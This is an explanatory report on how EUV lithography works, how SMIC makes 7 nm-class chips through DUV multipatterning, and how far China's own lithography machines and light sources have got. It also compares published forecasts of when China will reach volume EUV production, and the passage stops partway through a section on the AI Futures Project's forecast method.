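# When China will have its own EUV lithography machines: the forecasts and the evidence behind them

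## What is EUV lithography, and how does China make advanced chips without it?

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints computer chips using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (a nanometre, or nm, is a millionth of a millimetre). Chipmakers use it for the finest layers of the processors in new phones and AI data centres. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the machines, and none has gone to China. China is trying to build its own, and forecasts of when it will succeed run from about 2030 to the 2040s, partly because forecasters count different events as success.

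A chip is a stack of patterned layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. To make a layer, a factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film called photoresist. A machine called a lithography scanner then projects a circuit pattern onto the film from a master plate, the mask. The film serves as a stencil for etching the pattern into the wafer. A modern 7 nm chip takes more than 80 such lithography steps, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute that argues for tighter export controls. "7 nm" is the trade name of a generation of chip manufacturing, or node, not a measured size.

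### The path of the light

In an EUV machine, a generator shoots tiny droplets of molten tin into a chamber at 70 metres per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a much stronger pulse vaporises it into a plasma, a gas of charged particles, at about 500,000 kelvin. The plasma emits EUV light. ASML's machines repeat this 50,000 times a second to produce enough light for manufacturing. A curved mirror collects the light and sends it into the scanner, where more mirrors shape the beam and direct it onto the mask. The mask reflects the light in the pattern to be printed, and a last set of mirrors shrinks the image and focuses it on the wafer. All this happens in a near-vacuum because air, like almost everything else, absorbs EUV light.

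The light source is hard to build because it must be both bright and clean. According to heise online's *EUV Lithography*, a 2026 article, lasers of up to 40 kilowatts produce about 600 watts of EUV light. A brighter source lets a machine process more wafers. ASML plans a 1,000-watt source by 2030, which would raise output from roughly 220 wafers an hour to 330. The exploding tin also splatters, and would soon ruin the collecting mirror if it weren't removed. Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner* describes how a flow of hydrogen and oxygen turns the stray tin into gas and carries it away. Collectors in ASML's machines now typically last well over a year.

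EUV machines use mirrors because a lens would absorb the light. No single material reflects much EUV either, so each mirror is a stack of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick, whose faint reflections reinforce one another. Van Gerven (2017) still puts the loss at about 30 per cent per mirror. With ten mirrors, the number that Semiconductor Engineering's *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning EUV* gave in 2019, less than 3 per cent of the light survives, before any loss at the mask. The mirrors must also be almost perfectly smooth. If one were the size of Germany, according to ASML's *Lenses & mirrors*, its highest mountain would be one millimetre tall. The mask is also a mirror, with an absorbing layer that carries the pattern, and a tiny flaw in it can spoil the chips it prints.

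The mask and the wafer sit on moving tables called stages. The light passes through a narrow slit, so the stages must move in opposite directions to print the whole pattern. ASML's *Mechanics & mechatronics* gives accelerations of 5 g for the wafer and 15 g for the mask, with the two motions matched to the nanometre and the nanosecond. Sensors check the wafer's position some 20,000 times a second, to within about 60 picometres, less than the width of a silicon atom. Positioning errors worsen overlay, the precision with which one printed layer lines up with the layer beneath it.

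ASML solved these problems with other companies. Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* lists the German firms Trumpf for the laser and Zeiss for the optics, and Cymer, an American company that ASML bought in 2013, for the light source. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told the magazine that people who work on the source mostly do not know how the optics work. ASML spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years, according to its *EUV lithography systems*.

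### The resolution formula

The reward for this trouble is a shorter wavelength. Engineers describe fine patterns by their pitch, the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next, and the smallest half-pitch that a scanner can print in one exposure is:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k1 accounts for everything else in the process, and ASML gives its physical limit as 0.25.

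The main alternative to EUV is immersion DUV, the most capable kind of deep ultraviolet lithography. It uses 193 nm light and a layer of water between lens and wafer, and the water raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. With realistic values of k1, the two technologies compare like this:

- Immersion DUV: 0.28 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 40 nm
- EUV: 0.32 × 13.5 / 0.33 ≈ 13 nm

Refining immersion DUV further would gain little. ASML's immersion machines already print 38 nm, and the physical limit of k1 would only bring that down to about 36 nm. EUV can still improve, since ASML's newest generation raises the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55 and prints 8 nm.

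Under American pressure, the Dutch government has blocked ASML from shipping EUV machines to China since 2019, when the first was due to go to the chipmaker SMIC. ASML has meanwhile sold China many immersion DUV machines. According to Fedasiuk and Torres, Chinese buyers accounted for 70 per cent of its immersion DUV sales in 2024.

### Printing finer lines with coarser light

Chipmakers get past the 38 nm limit by multipatterning, which forms one fine layer using several coarser exposures or extra deposition and etching steps.

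The simplest version splits a dense pattern between two masks. The factory prints and etches every other line, coats the wafer again, then prints and etches the missing lines in the gaps. This halves the pitch, from about 76 nm to 38 nm, but it also makes the spacing between lines depend on overlay, which is how accurately the second exposure lines up with the first. If the second exposure lands 3 nm too far left, the gap to the left of each line it prints shrinks by 3 nm and the gap to the right grows by 3 nm.

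Self-aligned double patterning avoids that risk with a single exposure for the lines:

1. The scanner prints widely spaced "core" lines.
2. The factory deposits a thin film over them, which also coats their sides.
3. An etch removes the film from all flat surfaces and leaves a narrow wall, or spacer, on each side of every core line.
4. A further etch removes the core. Two thin lines now stand where there was one.

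Quadruple patterning repeats the last three steps, using the spacers as the new core, and produces four lines for each original. Core lines at a pitch of 128 nm become lines at 32 nm. The method makes only long parallel lines, but a circuit needs breaks in them, so the factory must add "cut" or "block" exposures. *First EUV lithography high volume manufacturing solution for N5 BEOL*, a 2017 article from the Belgian chip research centre imec, describes a wiring layer at 32 nm pitch that needs one immersion exposure for the lines and three more for the blocks. EUV could in principle print the same layer in one exposure.

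Exposing a layer several times reduces throughput. ASML's TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi, an immersion machine, exposes 330 wafers an hour. If a layer needs four exposures, the machine finishes that layer on about 82 wafers an hour. An EUV machine that exposes 220 wafers an hour, once each, finishes the layer 2.7 times as fast. In practice the immersion machine falls further behind. Lithos Graphien, a pseudonymous industry veteran, wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2023 that a factory can make 7 nm chips on older scanners by running them slowly, measuring alignment more often, keeping a wafer on the same machine for its critical layers, and stripping and reprinting any layer that prints badly. Reprinting 30 per cent of layers takes 30 per cent more scanners.

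Most layers of a chip are coarse enough to print in one exposure, which limits the extra scanner time needed without EUV. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese factories use one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, uses with EUV. Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm Lithography Choices*, published before EUV entered production, reported a much larger gap from ASML, which counted 34 lithography steps at 7 nm with immersion and nine with EUV. That count presumably covered only the critical layers.

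Extra steps also lower yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Suppose a process yields 80 per cent, and multipatterning adds 50 steps of deposition, etching and exposure, each of which leaves 99 per cent of chips unharmed. About 61 per cent of chips would survive all 50 added steps (0.99 to the power of 50), reducing the overall yield to 48 per cent. If each added step left 99.5 per cent unharmed, the overall yield would be 62 per cent. Small improvements in each step therefore raise yield substantially, and a factory with years of practice can do far better than a beginner with the same machines.

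Sources disagree on whether multipatterning is inherently more expensive than EUV. imec calculated that printing the blocks and the connections between layers with EUV would cut costs by 20 per cent. A SemiWiki article using 2021 cost estimates found the opposite for simpler cases, with two immersion exposures costing much less than one EUV exposure, and four costing less than two EUV exposures. That comparison includes the cost of patterning but not of chips lost during production, so it is most persuasive for layers that need only two passes.

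### What SMIC has made

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has taken the method further than many in the industry thought practical. In 2019 an ASML marketing director told Semiconductor Engineering that 5 nm chips would need six to eight immersion exposures for a critical layer, "which is not at all workable". By 2022 SMIC was shipping chips made with its first 7 nm process, N+1. A second version, N+2, followed in 2023 and was used for the Kirin 9000S, a phone processor from Huawei, SMIC's main customer.

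The evidence so far does not support rumours of a Chinese 5 nm chip. When a Huawei laptop was rumoured to contain one in 2025, the Canadian firm TechInsights, which takes chips apart to see how they were made, examined the processor. TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) reported that SMIC had used the same 7 nm process as before. SMIC did make a real advance with the Kirin 9030 that December. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified a third process, denser than N+2 but still much less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

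The most detailed public measurements of SMIC's N+3 process come from *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a teardown by the research firm SemiAnalysis. It reports a wiring pitch of 32.5 nm in the lowest metal layer, finer than the 36 nm in Intel's newest processors. Double patterning with immersion lithography can't reach that pitch, and the shapes of the lines are consistent with quadruple patterning. The comparison with Intel makes SMIC look better than it is, though, because the pitch of one layer doesn't by itself determine how many transistors fit on a chip.

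| Process | Transistors per mm² | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N6 | 107.7 million | In production, with some EUV | Ahmad and Wagner |
| SMIC N+3 | 113.4 million | In production, without EUV | Ahmad and Wagner |
| SMIC N+4 | 137.8 million | Projection | Ahmad and Wagner |
| TSMC N3P | about 224 million | In production | Epoch AI |

N+3 matches the density of TSMC's 6 nm process and has half the density of the process Nvidia uses for its newest AI chips. It does not match TSMC in power efficiency. An efficiency core in an Apple phone does 20 per cent more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's, although part of that gap comes from Huawei's designs rather than SMIC's manufacturing.

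Ahmad and Wagner think that SMIC can go one step further without EUV. Their projected N+4 would match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process, but at least one more wiring layer, and perhaps two, would be too fine for double patterning. They think each change is plausible on its own, but they expect the combination to take longer and cost more than the last step did.

Evidence on yield and cost is much weaker, because a teardown examines only chips that worked. Fedasiuk and Torres repeat an estimate that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 per cent. They do not make clear whether the extra cost is per wafer or per working chip. If it is per wafer, each working SMIC chip would cost nearly six times as much as TSMC's, assuming yields of 20 per cent for SMIC and 80 per cent for TSMC. Sohail, in *SMIC's Current 5nm Yields Rumored To Be In The 60-70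 Percent Range*, passed on a tipster's much higher yield figure, which others disputed. Both estimates are hard to reconcile with the teardowns, which have found no SMIC chip that equals a 5 nm product from TSMC.

A yield figure is also hard to interpret without the size of the chip. If defects occur at random, at 0.2 per square centimetre, about 76 per cent of chips the size of the Kirin 9030 (140 mm²) have no defects, compared with only 26 per cent of chips of 665 mm². Huawei's best AI chip of 2025 has two processor dies (separate pieces of silicon), each of that larger size. Huawei cut the dies to about 400 mm² for its 2026 model, and the research group Epoch AI thinks poor yield at SMIC is the likely reason. At the same defect rate, that change would raise the yield from 26 to 45 per cent.

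Even so, the process has spread beyond one company. Reuters reported in 2026 that Hua Hong has also begun making 7 nm chips, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. Ahmad and Wagner write that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong on the government's instructions.

### From EUV light to enough machines

China therefore already makes chips that other countries make with EUV, at a higher price and in a narrower range. A Chinese EUV machine would have to beat that multipatterning process before a chipmaker gained anything from it, and it would pass several milestones on the way:

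1. **EUV light.** The source emits light at 13.5 nm. A laboratory can get this far without usable mirrors or stages.
2. **A first printed pattern.** The light travels by way of the mask to the wafer and leaves fine lines in the photoresist.
3. **Working chips.** The machine helps to make the first functioning chips, in any quantity and at any cost. Overlay now has to hold across many layers.
4. **Volume production.** A factory manufactures commercially, month after month, at usable yield, throughput and reliability.
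5. **Enough machines to matter.** The builder can turn out copies, with spare parts and service, in numbers that change what the country's chip industry can make.

Many years can pass between a working prototype and commercial production. According to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*, ASML had a working prototype, a test machine that makes no chips for sale, in 2001. It installed machines at research partners from 2006, and Samsung and TSMC began commercial production with EUV in 2018 and 2019. China's reported prototype, completed in early 2025, had made no working chips when the article appeared.

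The number of EUV machines a factory needs depends on how productive each one is. A factory that processed 50,000 wafers a month and gave each wafer 15 EUV exposures would make 750,000 exposures a month. It would need seven machines if each handled 220 wafers an hour and ran 70 per cent of the time. If each handled 20 wafers an hour for the same share of the time, it would need 75.

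## How far have China's own lithography machines got?

China is much further along with DUV than with EUV. Chinese chipmakers are testing immersion DUV machines from Shanghai, and small-scale production of the machines reportedly began in 2026. The only Chinese EUV machine that has been publicly described in detail is a prototype in Shenzhen. When Reuters described it in December 2025, it had emitted EUV light but had made no working chips. Most of what outsiders know about these machines comes from anonymous sources.

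### SMEE

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) was founded in 2002, when the government wanted a Chinese "dry" DUV machine, one without the layer of water that immersion DUV uses. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, reports that SMEE earned about $50 million from an early model, then dropped it for lack of interest. In 2011 SMEE built a prototype of the SSA600, a dry machine that uses 193 nm light to make 90 nm chips, but it has not sold the model commercially. A Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to switch on such a machine in its factory.

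SMEE gives a rosier account, claiming in May 2025 that its 90 nm machine was in mass production, according to TrendForce's *China's SMEE Reportedly Wins RMB 110M Lithography Tool Contract Amid Domestic Push* (2025). The contract in that headline, though, was for an older type of machine, the SSC800/10, for which the science ministry paid about 110 million yuan ($16 million). Some people mistook it for the SSA800, the 28 nm immersion machine that SMEE has long been rumoured to be building, but it is a dry machine that uses 248 nm light, with a resolution of 110 nm and an overlay of 15 nm. ASML's best immersion machine has an overlay of 2.5 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (August 2026).

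The evidence for the SSA800 is weak. In December 2023 an SMEE shareholder announced online that the company had developed a 28 nm machine, but the post soon disappeared. In 2026 SMEE reportedly said at a trade show that its 28 nm machine was in the last stage of customer validation, but TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) attributes this to a post on a Chinese investment site.

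At a Shanghai trade fair that November, SMEE exhibited only models of dry scanners. 21世纪经济报道's *重大突破！我国新一代光刻机模型亮相* (2026) reported SMEE's claims that more than 90 per cent of the scanners' key components were Chinese, that its machines had processed over ten million wafers, and that they ran more than 92 per cent of the time. If these figures are right, SMEE has at last found customers in chip factories, but only for the coarser layers.

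### Yuliangsheng and Aishengna

Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up founded in 2022, has got further with immersion lithography. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing a Yuliangsheng machine, and *SMIC trials homegrown lithography kit* (Ma, 2025) attributes the report to two anonymous sources. The machine is meant to make 28 nm chips with single exposures and 7 nm chips with multipatterning. The Financial Times compared it to ASML's NXT:1950i, which came out in 2008.

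On 27 July 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun producing immersion DUV machines and planned to make about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. The next day, Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, published by Reuters, named the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. It cited one unnamed person, who said Aishengna was leading the work and had absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. Public records support part of this account. They show that Aishengna has existed since August 2023, has two state-owned shareholders and 7 billion yuan ($1 billion) of registered capital, and shares an address with Yuliangsheng. Aishengna has no website and has disclosed nothing about its work.

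It is unclear whether Aishengna has delivered any of the five machines. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had delivered its first five. Two days earlier, Reuters had reported that deliveries to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory-chip maker CXMT were expected during the year, and none of those companies answered its questions. On 5 November, *国产DUV光刻机量产突破 28nm设备加速替代* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, still described the deliveries as expected.

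Some Chinese immersion machines are in factories, according to a September 2026 report in the Financial Times. SMIC had bought machines from Yuliangsheng and was testing them, and Huawei was testing them on its own production lines. SMIC still used ASML's machines for production. The newspaper's sources expected Yuliangsheng to produce 12 machines by the end of 2026, while Chinese media reports put the number at six, according to All About Industries' *China plans delivery of five own DUV lithography machines this year*. These figures may include some of the same machines as Aishengna's five. TNW's *China's answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports* notes that nobody has confirmed on the record how the two companies are related.

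Even the target of 20 a year is well below the roughly 130 immersion machines ASML deploys in a typical year. Nobody has published the throughput or overlay of the Chinese machines. Reuters' source said they were far from matching ASML's, and analysts at the bank UBS put Chinese lithography at about the level ASML had reached in 2004.

The machines also depend on foreign parts. Two people told the Financial Times that Yuliangsheng uses projection lenses from Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, and industry insiders suggested the lenses could have come from China's second-hand market. That market may supply enough lenses for a handful of machines, but probably not for hundreds. Other critical components come from Japan, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026), and late deliveries by Chinese suppliers have slowed production.

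There is no good evidence that Aishengna makes EUV machines. The summary line of Griessel's *China Has Made Its Biggest Breakthrough Yet In Homegrown Chip Manufacturing* (2026) calls Aishengna the only manufacturer able to make them, but this looks like an editing mistake. The body of the article makes the same claim about "the company" right after a sentence about ASML, and the claim is true of ASML. Reuters describes Aishengna only as a maker of DUV machines.

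### The Shenzhen prototype

Potkin's *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West*, published by Reuters on 17 December 2025, describes the EUV prototype. According to two people with knowledge of the project, a team of former ASML engineers reverse-engineered the company's machines and completed the prototype in a high-security laboratory in early 2025. The team included recently retired Chinese-born engineers, and recruits worked under false names. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor. ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus, and after failing to match that size, the team made its own many times larger to get more power.

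The Chinese government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates the companies and state research institutes involved, which have thousands of engineers working on it. The team salvages parts from older ASML machines and buys other parts second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the final buyer. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China, so the salvaged machines were presumably DUV machines, which contain no EUV mirrors. The prototype also uses export-restricted parts from the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon, according to two sources. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines while a camera films each desk.

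The prototype was producing EUV light when Reuters reported on it, but it had not made any working chips. Potkin does not say whether it had printed a pattern on a wafer, a step that comes before making working chips. Tom's Hardware wrote in August 2026 that the prototype had not yet exposed a wafer, but seems to have been paraphrasing Reuters. The government aims to make working chips on the prototype by 2028, while people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Both dates are for the first working chips, not volume production.

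The Reuters story relies heavily on unnamed sources and gives no figures for the prototype's power, resolution or overlay. Huawei and the Chinese authorities did not respond to Reuters. The Global Times, a newspaper aligned with the Communist Party, attacked the use of unnamed sources but, as Asia Times noted, did not deny that the laboratory existed. Reuters did find documents showing that China had offered chip experts abroad signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan, but these are not evidence that China has a working machine.

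Earlier rumours about Chinese EUV machines have proved unreliable. In March 2025 Chinese media reported that Huawei was testing one in Dongguan, with trial production to follow that year and mass production in 2026, but no primary source confirmed this. Reuters' account is easier to believe, partly because it describes a crude machine that had not made a chip.

### Huawei, SiCarrier and Yuliangsheng

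Huawei is linked to the toolmakers through SiCarrier, a state-backed equipment company in Shenzhen that owns shares in Yuliangsheng. The AI Futures Project calls SiCarrier a Huawei spin-off and says former Huawei engineers reportedly staff both SiCarrier and Yuliangsheng. Huawei denies any affiliation with SiCarrier, but a person quoted in a news report reposted on SemiWiki said SiCarrier was working "very closely with needs and requests from Huawei".

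Huawei's venture arm and a fund that Huawei backs have both invested in Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, an optics maker that might one day replace Zeiss as a source of DUV lenses. The venture arm has also invested in Beijing RSLaser, which makes DUV light sources. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told the Financial Times that Huawei was playing "a project management role" in China's DUV effort.

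SiCarrier also has an EUV project, code-named Mount Everest. (Tom's Hardware gives that name to Yuliangsheng's DUV machine, apparently in error.) According to TrendForce, the Financial Times' sources said in September 2025 that the project was in its early stages. The Shenzhen prototype had been finished months before, so SiCarrier's project may be a separate one, or the newspaper's sources may not have known about the prototype. The AI Futures Project considers it unclear how the two projects are related and thinks both could belong to a wider network around Huawei.

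Patents are weak evidence of how far China's machines have got, because a company or institute can patent an idea without having built anything that works. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) describes patents on self-aligned quadruple patterning, Huawei's alternative to EUV. SMEE has filed a few EUV-related patents, and Reuters found that a team at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics had filed eight on EUV light sources within 18 months.

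### Light sources

Lin Nan, who led the Shanghai team, worked at ASML from 2015 to 2021 and is now a professor at Beihang University. No public evidence connects him to the Shenzhen laboratory. His group uses laser-produced plasma, the same method as ASML, but with a solid-state laser instead of a carbon dioxide one. In a paper published in March 2025, the group reported turning 3.42 per cent of the laser's energy into usable EUV light. Commercial sources need about 5.5 per cent, so a source with the group's efficiency would need about 1.6 times as much laser power to produce the same amount of light.

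An EUV source's power depends on its pulse energy and pulse rate as well as its efficiency. Lin's laser delivers at most 0.6 joules a pulse, which at 3.42 per cent efficiency would yield about 0.02 joules of EUV light. Ten such pulses a second would give 0.2 watts. ASML's rate of 50,000 pulses a second would give about 1,000 watts, but the laser would then have to sustain an output of 30 kilowatts.

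A team led by Zhao Yongpeng at the Harbin Institute of Technology uses discharge plasma to produce EUV light. A laser vaporises tin, and a high-voltage current then heats the vapour until it emits the light. Asia Times reports that Chinese media put the output at about 100 watts. It adds that such sources are hard to scale up and that companies usually use them for jobs such as inspecting masks.

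Researchers at Tsinghua University want to generate EUV light without tin. Their scheme, steady-state microbunching, would send electrons around a ring 100 to 150 metres in circumference, in bunches so short that the electrons radiate in step and produce far stronger light. The project has reportedly received funding for a test site in Xiongan, near Beijing, but Tom's Hardware still classes it as academic.

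The newest EUV light source comes from Langdao Silex, a start-up with roots in a different Tsinghua laboratory. In October 2026 it demonstrated a laser-produced plasma source that produced just over 15 watts, as Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reported. The company claims that 90 per cent of the components are Chinese and expects to commercialise the source in another three to five years. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, names output power and long-term stability as the main obstacles.

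| Developer | Method | Reported result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Laser-produced plasma | About 600 W in use; 1,000 W in a test | Company figures |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | Discharge plasma | About 100 W | Chinese media |
| Langdao Silex | Laser-produced plasma | Just over 15 W | Company demonstration |
| Lin Nan's team | Laser-produced plasma | 3.42% efficiency | Published paper |
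| Tsinghua University | Particle accelerator | No EUV source yet | Academic project |

Source power matters because photoresist needs a certain amount of light energy on every square centimetre before a pattern will form. A weaker source takes longer to deliver that energy, so the machine processes fewer wafers an hour. When ASML raised the source power of its NXE:3800E above 500 watts, throughput rose by 60 wafers an hour, according to *High-power EUV light sources (>500w) for high throughput* (2024).

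Langdao Silex's 15-watt light source has a fortieth of the power of the 600-watt sources in ASML's machines. With equally good mirrors and the same photoresist, each exposure would take 40 times as long, and throughput would fall from 220 wafers an hour to five or six. A factory would need 280 machines with this source to match seven of ASML's.

On the same assumptions, a 100-watt source like the one reported in Harbin would allow about 37 wafers an hour, which is slow but might be acceptable to a chipmaker that cannot buy anything better. *EUV bet settled as source powers climb* (2015) reported that the Japanese firm Gigaphoton described 140 watts that year as the output widely believed necessary for mass production. *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026) reported that ASML's 1,000-watt test in February 2026 points to an eventual 400 to 500 wafers an hour.

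### Mirrors and photoresist

Reuters' sources blamed optics for much of the prototype's lag behind ASML. One anonymous person said that the Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, made the machine operational by feeding EUV light into its optical system, but that the optics still needed significant refinement. To attract more experts, the institute advertised "uncapped" salaries on its website in March 2025 for lithography researchers with doctorates, and grants of up to 4 million yuan.

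Small flaws in the mirrors would greatly reduce the amount of light that gets through. If each of ten mirrors reflected 65 per cent of the light instead of 70, the share getting through all ten would fall from 2.8 to 1.3 per cent, and the source would need to be twice as powerful to maintain throughput. Reuters gives no measurements for the Changchun mirrors.

China also buys most of its photoresist abroad. Chinese suppliers have less than 1 per cent of the market for immersion DUV photoresist, according to James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. In a sign of growth in DUV resists, the Chinese company Dinglong announced new orders for nearly 1,000 gallons from two leading chipmakers, in a statement that tphuang reposted on a defence forum, in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*. That is only around 1 per cent of its new production line's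 annual capacity. Chinese firms have barely begun research on EUV photoresist, according to the AI Futures Project. A Chinese EUV machine that relied on Japanese photoresist would still be exposed to export controls.

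## When will China have EUV machines in production, and where do the dates come from?

Most forecasts put volume production in the second half of the 2030s or later. Dates around 2030 usually refer to an earlier milestone, such as a working machine. The main exception comes from the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users in September 2025 gave volume production before 2033 a 90 per cent chance. The table below starts with the earliest milestones and leaves out the Shenzhen project's own targets.

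| Who | When | Milestone | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | September 2025 | First Chinese-made EUV machine | Median June 2027 | 28 people's forecasts |
| Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis | March 2026 | "Pre-commercial" EUV machines | By 2030 | Expert judgement |
| Frank Rohmund, Zeiss | September 2026 | China's own EUV machine | About 15 years, so about 2041 | Expert judgement |
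| UBS analysts | September 2026 | China's own EUV machine | Unlikely before about 2036 | Patents and a comparison with ASML in 2004 |
| Metaculus users | September 2025 | Volume production with EUV in a Chinese factory | 90% before 2033 | Users' forecasts |
| Ahn Jin-ho, Hanyang University | April 2026 | Machines fit for volume production | Unlikely "within the next decade" | Difficulty of the optics and supporting technology |
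| AI Futures Project | June 2026 | Large-scale production at 5 nm | 2037 to 2044 | ASML's history |
| Christophe Fouquet, ASML | December 2024 and November 2026 | None | 10 to 15 years behind | China's lack of EUV |

### Years behind and years to go

Fouquet's figure of 10 to 15 years is an estimate of how far chipmaking in China trails chipmaking elsewhere today. He told the Dutch newspaper NRC in 2024 that because of the export ban "China will lag 10 to 15 years behind the West", according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*. Earlier that year, Fortune (2024) reported his view that China was a decade behind and would struggle to recreate EUV. He repeated the 10-to-15-year figure on a podcast in November 2026, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远！ASML CEO富凯：还要追赶10至15年* (2026).

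News reports easily turn such a lag into a forecast. The same Tom's Hardware article then estimates that China's own EUV machines will take 10 to 15 years "at best". The 凤凰网 headline says that China still has 10 to 15 years of catching up to do.

The two readings give different dates. Counting 10 to 15 years forward from November 2026 gives 2036 to 2041. If China instead reaches each milestone 10 to 15 years after the leaders, who began commercial production with EUV around 2019, it will begin commercial production between 2029 and 2034. Fouquet did not predict either range. His figure stayed the same for two years, but if he had been counting down to a fixed date, it would have fallen by two years.

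Fouquet said that the DUV machines ASML now sells to China use a platform from 2015, and that ASML has gone through "eight generations" since. That doesn't measure China's EUV lag either. The Hungarian site HardverFokusz.hu's *ASML* (2026) also counts from the newest machines that China may buy, but dates them to 2013. The 2015 date fits better, because ASML introduced the NXT:1980Di, an immersion machine that China can still import, that year. Neither report makes clear whether the eight generations include EUV machines.

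The Zeiss estimate is harder to classify because the sources report it differently. According to 권 (2026), in *자이스 "中 EUV, ASML 따라잡는 데 15년…수출규제는 역효과*, Rohmund, who runs the company's chip division, agreed with a suggestion that 15 years was a reasonable estimate of the time China would need to develop its own EUV machine. That wording points to about 2041. But Rahmoune (2026), in *Machine EUV : la Chine aurait encore 15 ans de retard*, and the German article *EUV-Lithografie-Technologie* (2026) both present the 15 years as a lag.

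ASML and Zeiss both have a financial interest in China being seen as far behind, because this makes further DUV sales look safe and reassures investors that no rival is close. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, according to Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*. Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, argues that selling China machines more than ten years behind the frontier preserves the gap, as 凤凰网's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026) reported. He also said that ASML has held nearly 100 per cent of the Chinese lithography market for almost 30 years. Zeiss's chip subsidiary supplies EUV optics only to ASML, which owns 24.9 per cent of the subsidiary.

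Their estimates may still be right. These companies know better than anyone how hard the machines are to build, but they know much less about what China has built. Rohmund himself said that China's rate of progress was hard to gauge.

### Forecasts of different events

UBS thinks China is unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026), which summarises reports by Bloomberg and BigGo Finance. UBS compares China with the ASML of 2004, which needed roughly another 15 years to begin mass-producing EUV machines. The same interval would put Chinese mass production at about 2041. UBS expects volume production of Chinese immersion DUV machines in two to five years, or between 2028 and 2031.

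Ahn, a materials scientist who specialises in EUV, considers a one-off demonstration possible but a machine for volume production unlikely "within the next decade". The Star's *China’s EUV goals not likely this decade* applies this to the years to 2030, but taken literally, the phrase covers the years to 2036.

Patel's prediction is compatible with all of the later dates. As the AI Futures Project points out, "pre-commercial" would describe every EUV machine ASML had from 2006 to 2019. A pre-commercial Chinese machine in 2030 might be anywhere from one to 13 years away from commercial production.

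The early date on Metaculus has a similar problem, because the question asks when China will make a "fully functional" EUV machine, and a single prototype might count. Few people have also made forecasts. An August 2025 snapshot of Metaculus' *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?* (2023) shows only 27 forecasters and a median of November 2027. A month later there were 28, and the median had moved five months earlier.

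The site's 90 per cent forecast counts against the later dates because it concerns volume production. But the question as worded is only whether a Chinese factory will use EUV, so imported machines might count. The forecast also predates Reuters' description of the Shenzhen prototype.

The Forecasting Initiative at RAND, an American research organisation, asked more precisely whether a Chinese organisation would produce, before 2030, EUV machines that could process at least 90 wafers an hour. At that speed, a factory would need about two and a half times as many machines as it would at ASML's 220 wafers an hour. In a companion question, the Initiative set a threshold of 140 wafers an hour for immersion DUV machines before 2026.

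RAND's *How to Forecast China’s Lithography Leap* compared crowd forecasts like these with an expert panel's judgement. The panel was slightly more accurate, according to ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China’s Lithography Leap* (2026). That result can only concern the study's 2026 deadline, since its other deadline, 2030, has not yet passed.

### The forecast from ASML's history

The AI Futures Project, working with the publication The Substrate, shows how it reached its dates. Its starting estimate, or base rate, is how long a comparable effort took ASML. It forecasts when China will have EUV machines capable of making 5 nm chips, and immersion DUV machines capable of making 7 nm chips, in large-scale commercial use.

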